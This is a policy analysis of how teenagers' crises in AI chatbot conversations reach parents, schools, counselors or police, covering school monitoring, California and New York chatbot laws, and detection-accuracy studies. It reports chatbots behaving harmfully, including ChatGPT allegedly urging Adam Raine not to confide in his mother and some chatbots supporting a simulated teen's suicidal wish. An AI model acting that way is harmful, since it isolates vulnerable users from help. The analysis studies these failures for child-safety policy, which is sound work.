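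LGBTQ students face a particular risk because a message about distress may also reveal a sexual orientation or gender identity they have not told their family about. The Vancouver documents potentially outed at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, even though most staff surveyed during the pilot had found it helpful. A national report by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that monitoring was more likely to bring LGBTQ students into contact with the police, according to EdSurge's *Surveillance Tools Are Supposed To Keep Students Safe* (2022).

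The alerts also create records that can leak. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 documents with students' names on them, including diary entries and role-play with AI chatbots. Anyone with the links could open the files without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night.

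Monitoring may also change what students are willing to write or search for. In a 2022 survey, six in ten students said they were less inclined to express their true thoughts and feelings when they knew somebody was monitoring them, according to *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024). A student in Owasso told reporters she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

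This is a problem for detection as well as for privacy. The software works only if students write honestly where it can read them, and the Vancouver counselor said students find a way around it once they know it flags them. The obvious way is to use a private chatbot account on a phone. Keeping the monitoring secret is a poor solution, though. In Durham, a teacher who did not know about the pilot promised a student confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to what the student had written. The Highline student was able to ask for help through the system because the student knew it existed.

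### Student chatbots and mental health apps with staff behind them

Some chatbots for young people have a route to an adult built in. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for school students, screens everything they type for signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, abuse or harassment. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, a study of the program, describes what happens next:

1. The chatbot tells the student that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly.
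2. If the student says yes, it asks what is happening and gives a questionnaire to judge how serious the risk is.
3. It directs the student to a hotline such as 988 and helps them write a safety plan.
4. Meanwhile, the system emails and texts school staff with the message and the student's answers.

This takes care of asking the student, which many adults find very hard, and the counselor starts with far more information than a parent gets from OpenAI. It also gives the student a chance to correct a mistake before the school learns of it.

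The process is weakest when a student taps "no". A member of Alongside's clinical team then reads the conversation within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm. Some students may deny a real risk, and a student in immediate danger could wait up to a day for that review.

AI mental health apps for teenagers can act faster. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them with explicit disclosures like those it had typed into ChatGPT, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. The Institute accepts that ChatGPT is a larger, more global product and some difference in how it works is reasonable. Its comparison covers only explicit disclosures, so it doesn't show how often the apps would phone a parent about a song lyric or a misunderstood joke.

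A phone call is harder to overlook than an email, and the caller can find out whether anyone is with the teenager. But a parent still gets the news. If the teenager is afraid of that parent, Alongside's message to the school may be safer, provided somebody there reads it in time.

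## Laws and product rules that rely on parents and schools

OpenAI and Meta alert parents voluntarily. California and New York now regulate what chatbot companies do when a young user is in danger, and their laws place nearly all the duties on the companies. None of the two states' four main laws requires adults to take a course or companies to tell a school about a student. Guidance for teachers, such as Pennsylvania's guide, instead relies on adults to notice when a student is in danger.

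| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to notice a crisis | Who hears about it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | In force | The company | The young user, through a crisis referral | No set time |
| California's SB 1119 (2026) | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | The company | The young user, and possibly a linked parent | "As soon as practicable" for the parent |
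| New York's Article 47 (2025) | In force | The company | The young user, through a crisis referral | Promptly |
| New York's Article 48 (2026) | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Nobody | No notice required |
| Pennsylvania's guide for educators | Guidance | Teachers | Whoever the school's protocol names | Set by the school |

### Crisis referrals that reach only the young user

Under SB 243, a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. New York's Article 47 also requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions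 Operating in New York State*.

Under these laws, an automatic referral replaces the adult's role of noticing, asking and referring. They rely on the young person to act on it. In Adam Raine's case, a chatbot repeated such advice many times without getting anyone else involved.

SB 243 also requires a protocol but doesn't set a success rate for it. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's later test, ChatGPT left out a hotline in 23% of its replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that warranted a crisis resource. That omission rate doesn't by itself prove a breach of SB 243.

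From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. The data will not include how many users called the number they were given.

### How Adam's Law treats notice to parents

Nobody has settled when a company should tell a parent about a child's AI conversations. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general left that choice to the main AI companies, urging them to publish a protocol defining "whether and when" they would report conversations about self-harm, violence or drugs to parents, mental health professionals or the police.

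California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it grew partly out of a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed together in early 2026 and dropped after child safety groups criticised it. The analysis treats general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, so the law extends well beyond apps built for romance or friendship.

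The signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child about the notice;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

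A company can therefore comply by adding a helpline button without notifying any parent. If the child has no linked account, the button is the only option. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" among the bill's main features. A parent who reads it could easily expect an alert that the law does not guarantee.

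The version that the Assembly committee considered in July was much stronger on this point:

| | July version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The account shows a substantial risk of any covered harm | The company determines that suicide or self-harm is a credible and imminent threat |
| Notice to a linked parent | Required | One of two options |
| Deadline | 12 hours | As soon as practicable |
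| Exception if notice would endanger the child | Not in the committee's summary | Yes |

"Covered harm" includes severe psychological harm, so the July version might have led to alerts about sexual conversations or extreme dependence. The signed law does not require alerts about either.

The change in what triggers the duty may matter more than the loss of the deadline. In the signed law, the duty begins when the company determines that there is a threat, so it never begins if the company overlooks the conversation. The exception for danger at home is an improvement, but it helps only if the company knows about the danger. Many real teenagers might not mention an abusive parent in the chat, as the Institute's invented 14-year-old did.

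If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, it must also notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The quoted phrase could mean that the company learned of the self-harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it.

Adam Raine's report of his first suicide attempt might have obliged OpenAI to try to reach a parent, if that report counts as the company learning of the harm. OpenAI could have replied that a risk score is not knowledge of harm, or that it had no contact details for a parent. This duty also lacks the explicit exception for a dangerous parent, which looks like an oversight.

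### Limits that apply unless a parent changes them

The default settings in Adam's Law rely less on parents' attention. Unless a parent changes them, the chatbot can't carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The company may not loosen any of these settings without a linked parent account.

These limits are strictest for families that have never linked accounts, and those families get no parental alerts. Juliana Peralta's parents had never heard of Character.AI, and they would not have needed to find the app for the limits to apply. The limits mainly address growing dependence, which OpenAI and Meta don't list as a reason for an alert. It is uncertain whether the limits would reduce dependence. The daily limit covers one company's chatbots, so a teenager who runs out of time can open another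 company's.

The limits could also help alerts reach parents, because a 15-year-old who wants a third hour has a reason to link accounts with a parent. The 15-year-old could instead pose as an adult. California plans to make this harder from 2027 by having phones and computers send apps an age signal, but the parent sets the age when configuring the device. The scheme therefore still depends on an adult, though only for a single step taken long before any crisis.

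Companies can avoid most of these duties by excluding children, as Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would. Minors who use the product anyway will look like adults to the company, so it will not notify their parents.

The law requires companies to promote parental controls with reminders and tutorials. By 2028, they must also test whether parents and children can find and use the safety features. These requirements are the closest the law comes to training adults, but learning to find a time limit will not prepare a parent to ask a child about suicide.

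SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in some legal protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. It sets no date for the deletion, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 2027. Most of the replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. Companies may well keep the old protections in the meantime, and the duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service continues.

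### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's Article 48 prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behavior with users under 18, including sexually explicit content, flattery and any claim to have human emotions. It does not rely on an adult to notice a problem. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only about two months to prepare.

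The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the most important ban for the five-link chain. It prohibits a chatbot from encouraging a minor to keep their conversations secret, to isolate themselves, or to avoid seeking help from professionals or "appropriate adults". California will require reasonable measures against similar replies. Both laws target replies like ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to open up to his mother.

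These bans protect a young person's ability to tell somebody, the only route that doesn't depend on an adult spotting a sign. They can help only if the young person has a suitable adult to tell and wants to tell them. In Common Sense Media's survey, only a third of the young people who had seen something wrong from a chatbot told a trusted adult. Nobody has measured how much chatbots' own advice contributes to young people not telling adults, so the bans could help a great deal or hardly at all.

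Two of the other bans could hinder detection. One stops a chatbot from asking unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt". If a girl writes that she has given away her favourite things, a trained gatekeeper would ask whether she is thinking about suicide, but a cautious company might program its chatbot not to.

A chatbot also may not use information about a minor's health or personal life that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. Read literally, this rule could stop the chatbot from connecting a minor's goodbye tonight with a suicide attempt last week. The text makes no exception for safety, although California's definition of memory does. A company could argue that a separate monitoring program is not part of the companion's design, and New York's attorney general can write rules to clarify the point. Doing so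 before January would be worthwhile because Article 47 still requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. The Business Council, a business group, went further in its memo on an earlier draft, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so some may well decide that shutting minors out is cheaper than working out what the law allows.

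### Bills in Congress

The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies' chatbots to solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). No later vote is known.

A ban would prevent some harmful conversations whether or not an adult is paying attention. But it depends on companies being able to tell who is a minor, and ChatGPT failed to do this in the Institute's week-long test. Civil liberties and privacy groups also consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

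California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he argued that adolescents have to learn how to use AI safely. A ban might also remove the only place where a young person with nobody to confide in writes about being in danger, though this would matter only if somebody would have acted on the record.

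Two other Senate bills emphasize parents more. The SAFE KIDS Act lists "parental empowerment" among its aims, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

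The House passed an online safety package in June, but a competing Senate measure made the package's future uncertain (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

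### What the rules expect of schools

Pennsylvania's guide for educators places the heaviest demands on adults because it starts with a teacher noticing a change in a student. Directing teachers to their school's protocol strengthens referral, but only for the students whose problems they notice. The counselors, nurses and disciplinary staff in the New York screening study missed about half of the students with a significant problem. A classroom teacher with a list of warning signs will probably do worse, and few teachers have had training on chatbot harm.

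States could cover chatbots in the suicide prevention training that many already require for school staff. This would be cheap and might help the teachers whom students trust. But the comparison of US states found no link between requiring this training and youth suicide rates, so covering chatbots in it would be a poor substitute for duties on companies.

The California and New York laws don't require a chatbot company that knows a student is in danger to tell the school, and the company usually wouldn't know which school to call. There is a reasonable case for telling schools more, because a counselor can be a safer person to alert than a violent father and is often trained to ask follow-up questions. But a legal duty to alert schools would require companies to collect the name of every young user's school, and would send more alerts to counselors who are already short of time.

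Adam's Law requires companies to give third parties, which would include teachers, a way to report child safety incidents directly. A counselor who finds that a chatbot has been encouraging a student to starve herself could then report it to the company as well as refer the student, though the law doesn't require the company to reply.

### The case for relying on families

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), an analysis from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for transparency, targeted safeguards and stronger parental controls. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification, and warns that restrictions could cut children off from beneficial tools.

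Part of the argument for relying on parents is that they already decide what their children may do, and families reasonably differ on what to allow. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that California's time limits would treat a 17-year-old doing schoolwork like any other child. Letting parents adjust the limits partly answers this objection, at least for teenagers whose parents will do it.

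Parents also know their own child, but parents in the Philadelphia study often missed suicidal thoughts. Knowing their child is therefore a better reason to let parents interpret alerts than to expect them to notice problems without alerts.

Privacy from companies is harder to assess. A parent who talks to a teenager about chatbots gives the company no new information, whereas a company must scan private conversations to detect danger and estimate every user's age to protect minors. This is a good argument for families acting on their own, but it doesn't favour parental alerts over other forms of escalation, because the company has to scan the same messages before it can alert anyone. An alert also reduces the teenager's privacy at home.

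### The case against

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported Adam's Law, argued that parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, similarly argued for New York's bill in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, saying that parents need someone else to look out for children's interests too. The evidence on what parents notice supports both arguments.

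Parents also can't change how a chatbot behaves when nobody is watching. They can limit how long their child uses it, but only the company can prevent it from praising a suicide plan during that time. Rules about the chatbot's replies and rules about alerts therefore solve different problems, and California's law seems right to include both.

Making parents responsible for oversight may also shift the blame to them. New York's law voids any contract term that shifts liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the chatbot, so a company can't use its terms of service to make parents liable. California lets families sue if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or prohibited replies.

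Whether a company complies with California's crisis rule depends on what it sends or offers, and the rule doesn't require it to check whether anybody responded. If a parent is asleep when the alert arrives, the company has met its duty under that rule even though no adult has stepped in to help the teenager.

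## When software should escalate without waiting for an adult to notice

In automated escalation, software flags a conversation and passes it to a person or service before any adult has noticed a problem. It can reach teenagers whose parents and teachers see nothing wrong, but it can also lead to police visiting a family's home over a joke. How often each happens depends on how accurate the software is and, even more, on how rare real danger is among the teenagers it monitors.

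### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Three numbers determine the positive predictive value, or PPV, of an alert system:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{share at risk}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{share at risk} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{share at risk})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 200 of them are in acute crisis. Software with 80% sensitivity detects 160 of them. Even with 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 teenagers who are not in crisis. Only 160 of the 1,158 alerts, or about 14%, are correct.

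Now suppose that trained people review every flag, and that they keep 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones:

| | Flags to review | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | None | 160 | 998 | 14% | 40 |
| Software, then human review | 1,158 | 144 | 50 | 74% | 56 |
| More sensitive software, then human review | 5,180 | 171 | 250 | 41% | 29 |

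Review makes the alerts far more trustworthy, but it also leads to 16 more missed crises. A company could make up for these misses with software that flags more readily, as in the last row, where sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Reviewers then find 27 more teenagers in crisis, but they have more than four times as much to read and send five times as many false alerts.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what an alert does. Without review, there are about six false alerts for every correct one, so alerts do more good than harm only if a correct one helps more than six times as much as a false one hurts. That is probably true of offering a hotline number, which a teenager who doesn't need it can ignore, but probably not of sending the police.

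The figure of 200 crises is invented, but its order of magnitude is plausible. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1.2 million people a week discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. That is a little over one in a thousand of its users. The estimate covers all ages, and many of these people may not be in acute crisis.

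Predicting who will die by suicide is much harder than recognising who is in danger now. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a review of 17 machine learning models, most of which had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1% or less for suicide death. PPV is this low because suicide deaths are rare. If 7 in 100,000 young people die by suicide in a year, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about once in 180 alerts. Software should therefore escalate based on what a teenager is describing now, which a person can check by asking.

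### How accurately software and people detect risk

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in live conversations. In simulations, chatbots do well when a teenager states suicidal thoughts explicitly, and worse when the teenager only hints at them or the signs are spread over many messages. When researchers posing as a teenage girl wrote of wanting to join her AI friends "in eternity", 30% of the chatbots they tested supported the idea.

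The best recent result comes from a study of adults. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a mental health chatbot with clinicians on call. After each conversation, a language model read the transcript and alerted the clinicians if it found signs of current suicidal thoughts. In a separate test on dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled, the model flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 that contained no warning signs.

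That is a specificity of 99.4%. If each of the 100,000 hypothetical teenagers had one conversation, it would produce about 650 false alerts and 200 correct ones. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 97.7% to 99.8%, so between 8% and 50% of the alerts might be correct. The test was also easier than real life because the comparison left out ambiguous dialogues.

Teenagers' everyday messages are harder to judge. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers in high-risk groups typed on their own phones. Trained staff read the entries and judged 749 of them, or 0.44%, to be about suicide. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, found 86% of those entries, but only 36% of the entries it flagged were about suicide. These figures imply that its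 specificity was above 99% but that it still raised about 50 false flags per teenager, because the teenagers typed an average of nearly 8,000 entries each.

A simple list of words and phrases adapted to teenage slang found the same share of suicide-related entries, and 57% of its flags were correct. A larger share of its flags was false in a younger, lower-risk group, where only 0.06% of entries were about suicide.

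Even when a flagged entry is about suicide, it is usually not an emergency. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group. About half were about suicide, and an estimated 14.5% of those, or roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries, expressed the teenager's own serious and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About a fifth of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, such as typing "kms" (kill myself) after missing a bus. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes about as often as the others, so ignoring the jokes might do little harm, though the study was too small to be sure.

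GPT-4o mini was poor at identifying the serious entries. It caught 65% of them, and only 34% of the entries it flagged were serious. Newer models are far more capable and would probably do better, but no known study has repeated the test with one. Unlike a program that only reads, a chatbot can also ask the teenager what they meant.

Some of the error comes from the task itself, since experts disagree too. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to 25. All the transcripts came from girls and young women. Four of the service's own suicide specialists rated each one on a scale of risk factors. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic similar to kappa:

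| Risk level | Agreement among the four specialists |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 |
| Moderate | 0.67 |
| High | 0.63 |
| Very high | 0.76 |

The specialists agreed most about low-risk patients and least about high-risk ones, for whom an alert matters more. On the same transcripts, Mixtral, an older open model, identified only about 31% of the very-high-risk cases even with the best instructions. In one case, its output included both the patient's confirmation of a suicide plan and the conclusion that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake often, but a better model can't resolve the specialists' disagreement about the correct risk rating.

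Grading a chatbot's replies seems easier for a model. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about the safety of replies in simulated crises as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. A company could use such a model to audit its chatbot, but the result doesn't show that the model can tell which teenager is in danger. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* concludes that existing research doesn't show that such models are ready for real-time decisions in services for adolescents.

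Some mental health chatbots already check for risk in two stages. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a fast program flags possible risks and a slower language model rechecks them. If the model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a second check for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events before the system escalates.

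In the second stage, a person can also ask the user directly. Supportiv, the service that Shukla and colleagues studied, runs small group chats with human moderators. A moderator followed up about 71 seconds after a software alert and asked "Do you want to kill yourself right now?", much as QPR teaches. Users who said yes, or who could not confirm that they were safe, got a screen of one-click crisis contacts. The researchers report that the software and moderators agreed 90.3% of the time. However, the researchers all work or used to work for Supportiv, and the moderators had seen the software's alerts, so this isn't an independent test of the software or the moderators.

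### From a correct alert to a teenager who gets help

Detection is only one of the steps that have to succeed before a parental alert helps anyone. In the invented example, software and reviewers together detect 72% of crises. If one teenager in ten has a linked account and half of the alerted parents get help in time, the result is:

0.10 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.036

So about seven of the 200 teenagers get help this way. Perfect detection would raise that to ten.

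Software can offer help inside the chat without a linked account or a human review. If it detected 80% of 200 crises and immediately offered to connect each teenager to a crisis counselor, it would help as many teenagers as the parental alert even with only about one in 22 accepting and getting help. With one in five, it would help 32. But Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the crisis resources that chatbots suggest. They cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had recommended, and some had found the suggestion distressing.

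Zuromski and colleagues propose testing a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counselor. They work for Crisis Text Line, which might receive such handoffs, so they have a stake in the idea. It is still worth testing, because a teenager who won't dial a number may be willing to keep typing to a counselor.

The Sona study is the best measurement of the last step. On average, clinicians tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, much faster than OpenAI's target of one hour for parents. In the first group, they phoned and then emailed, and reached 31% of the people who triggered alerts. In the second group, they added text messages and reached 42%. Of the 98 successful contacts in that group, 58 were by phone and 28 by text.

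The app had told these adults to expect a call, so the figures don't measure how often a parent would answer. They do show that clinicians may reach fewer than half of the people concerned even when the software scores nearly perfectly on test dialogues. In the first group, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot, in 444 further conversations. A chatbot in that position could at least mention the missed call and offer another way to talk to someone.

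### Where parents and experts would set the threshold

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The parents tended to judge a conversation by single events, so one mention of suicide or some flirting could be enough for them to consider it high risk. The experts looked at how often something happened, how long it had gone on and whether it was getting worse.

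Experts and parents also disagreed about when software should alert parents. Experts generally wanted alerts only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, because they feared closer monitoring would damage trust. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters, and one wanted a notice about "even the most minor conversation". Both groups preferred alerts that explain the context and suggest how to raise the subject, without a full transcript.

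The experts did not all agree on what counts as a crisis. One thought a chatbot company should report any mention of suicide, as a counselor would. Another would offer a hotline after a passing mention and tell parents only if the mentions became a pattern.

Most of the 24 parents interviewed for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) wanted a real-time alert when their child asked about a sensitive topic. Many also wanted the chatbot to direct the child to a person. The scenarios were mild, such as a child asking whether to climb on the roof to see the stars better. Each was a single question and reply, so the parents had no pattern to weigh. Some parents had children as young as six, for whom a low threshold for alerts makes more sense than for a 17-year-old.

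Both studies are small and record opinions about alerts, not their effects. Still, judging single messages and judging patterns suit different dangers. If a teenager describes a plan for tonight, waiting for a pattern could be fatal. Dependence, however, can only be established from a pattern. A parent who gets an alert for every sensitive topic may also stop opening them and miss a serious one.

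### Matching the route to the danger

No known trial has compared the possible routes, so the last column of this table is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness | When software should start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline or live counselor offered in the chat | Available at once, and nobody at home needs to know | The teenager has to accept | Any sign of current suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
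| Trained reviewer | Can recognise jokes, fiction and past events | Takes time, and a stranger reads private messages | Before an alert leaves the chat, unless an attempt is under way |
| Parent | Can stay with the teenager and lock away medicines | May be asleep, unlinked or dangerous | A plan, an attempt, or suicidal thoughts that keep returning |
| School counselor | Trained to ask, and safer than some homes | Often off duty, and the company may not know the school | When the teenager chooses one, or home is unsafe |
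| Emergency services | Can go to a teenager whom nobody else can reach | An error can bring police to the door | An attempt under way, or an immediate plan when nobody else responds |

These routes can run at the same time. In the invented example, software can offer a live counselor to all 1,158 flagged teenagers while reviewers decide which families to alert. The 16 teenagers whom the reviewers wrongly dismiss would then at least have been offered help.

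When the chatbot itself is causing harm, such as by encouraging self-harm or writing sexual messages to a 13-year-old, the company should stop those replies before deciding whom to tell. The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed strongly agreed that explicit sexual content is wrong for minors, but they disagreed about milder romance. Twelve found it acceptable under some conditions, while six rejected it for anyone under 18. Some families would therefore welcome an alert about a crush and others would find it intrusive, so parents should be able to choose whether to get one.

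Growing dependence is rarely urgent enough to justify an alert at night. A weekly summary of hours, which one parent suggested for risky topics, would work better. It would give the parent something to talk about without disclosing what the teenager wrote.

### Homes where telling a parent is dangerous

If telling a parent were dangerous in 5% of the homes in the invented example, about ten of the 194 alerts that pass review would go to such a home. The number would probably be higher, because abuse at home can itself put a teenager in crisis. Zuromski and colleagues note that research has not addressed how a chatbot could identify such homes.

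The simplest way to find out whether it is safe to tell a parent is for the chatbot or a reviewer to ask the teenager before an alert goes out. They could also ask which other adult the teenager would trust. A Dutch gatekeeper did much the same for the student who chose her doctor over her parents. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive notifications about them. A similar option for teenagers could let a 15-year-old name an aunt or a coach, ideally when opening the account rather than during a crisis.

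A teenager who wants nobody to interfere could falsely say that home is unsafe, so that answer should still trigger an alert, but to someone else. A teenager might also name someone harmful, such as an older boyfriend who is causing the trouble, so a reviewer should be able to pick a different contact. For a teenager with no safe adult to name, a crisis counselor or a child protection service is a better choice than alerting a parent only because no other contact exists.

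### When nobody answers

When someone doesn't respond after an alert, that is weak evidence that they are safe. Clinicians completed 71 follow-up assessments in the second Sona group, and only one found a participant who was currently thinking about suicide. This participant had triggered an alert a month earlier but hadn't responded to phone calls, emails or texts. The second time, the participant again didn't answer the phone but replied to a text and described concrete plans.

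Sona's clinicians got repeated prompts until they recorded what happened with each alert, and the records for all 365 alerts were complete. A chatbot company could similarly ask parents to confirm that they have read an alert and are with the teenager. If nobody confirmed within a few minutes, the alert would go to a second contact, and in an immediate crisis to a service staffed at that hour. School monitoring companies already work through contact lists this way.

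Some warning signs also appear when adults are unavailable. In the study of phone keyboards, suicide-related entries were most frequent between midnight and 6 a.m., when most parents and counselors are asleep. Sona had clinicians on call 24 hours a day, five days a week, but eight of its 50 conversational alerts came on the weekend.

According to OpenAI's help page, parents can set "quiet hours" when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Quiet hours may improve sleep and reduce dependence, but they also prevent any written record at the times when a disclosure may be most likely. A teenager locked out at 2 a.m. might wake a parent, or might open another chatbot that isn't linked to anyone. A reasonable compromise would keep a way to reach a crisis counselor open all night.

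### When a chatbot company calls the police

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI promised to try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, to contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Its later documents are less definite. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies law enforcement about an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it described no such step for a user who may be suicidal. According to *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, ChatGPT urges teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources themselves.

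If the software in the invented example called the police after every flag, officers would go to 998 homes with no crisis to reach 160 with one. After human review, they would go to 50 homes with no crisis and 144 with one. Even that is too many false visits for a system that handles millions of teenagers, so the police should be called only when an attempt is under way, or when the teenager has stated a plan and no one else can be reached.

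A company can also involve the police through a crisis service. When the Sona participant with concrete plans refused to make a safety plan, the clinician tried the emergency contact without success and then called the county's mental health crisis service, which arranged for local police to visit. The participant denied any suicidal intent, got information about local help and did not go to an emergency department. One case can't show whether the visit prevented a death or the danger had already passed.

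The objection to reserving emergency services for so few cases is that some teenagers will die while a company tries other contacts. That is a strong reason to keep the wait short, and to skip it when a teenager has already taken pills. It is a weaker reason to send police on the first flag, because a frightening visit over a joke may teach a teenager and their friends never to mention suicide to a chatbot again.

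### Teenagers who stop confiding

Bloom and colleagues warn that young people who know about monitoring may disclose less or move to less monitored platforms. Teenagers already use coded spellings such as "sewerslide" for suicide. One expert interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought no young person would feel safe on a service that logged every conversation for parents.

This loss would not show up in the usual accuracy figures. If alerts led 30% of teenagers in crisis to stop writing about it, software that detects 80% of written disclosures would find only 56% of crises. Its score on test dialogues would still be 80%, and the company might see fewer alerts and mistake that for progress.

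Nobody has measured how large the effect is. The seven Sona users who gave interviews were mostly glad that a clinician had contacted them, and one said it made them "respect the app more". But they were paid adults who had agreed to take part, and a clinician called them, not a parent. Several were surprised to hear from a person even though the app had told them it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up that plainly warns of a possible call, because nobody reads the terms of service. Teenagers should get the same warning, even if some then write less, because a secret alert would damage their trust more once they found out.

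### Which tasks suit software and which need an adult

Software should read every message, because no parent could and the warning may not appear anywhere else. The drawback is that a company scans the private conversations of 99,800 teenagers to find 200, and most of them gain nothing from it. A chatbot already has to process each message to reply, so scanning it adds less intrusion than scanning a private letter would. The company can intrude much more through what it keeps and whom it tells, so it should use the scan to catch immediate danger, not to report every sensitive topic to parents.

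Software should also ask the first question, since it is present when the teenager writes. But a chatbot that asks kindly may seem like enough help. Zuromski and colleagues warn that this could lead young people to put off turning to a person while their symptoms get worse. After asking about suicide, the chatbot should therefore quickly offer a live counselor, and repeat the offer if the teenager refuses.

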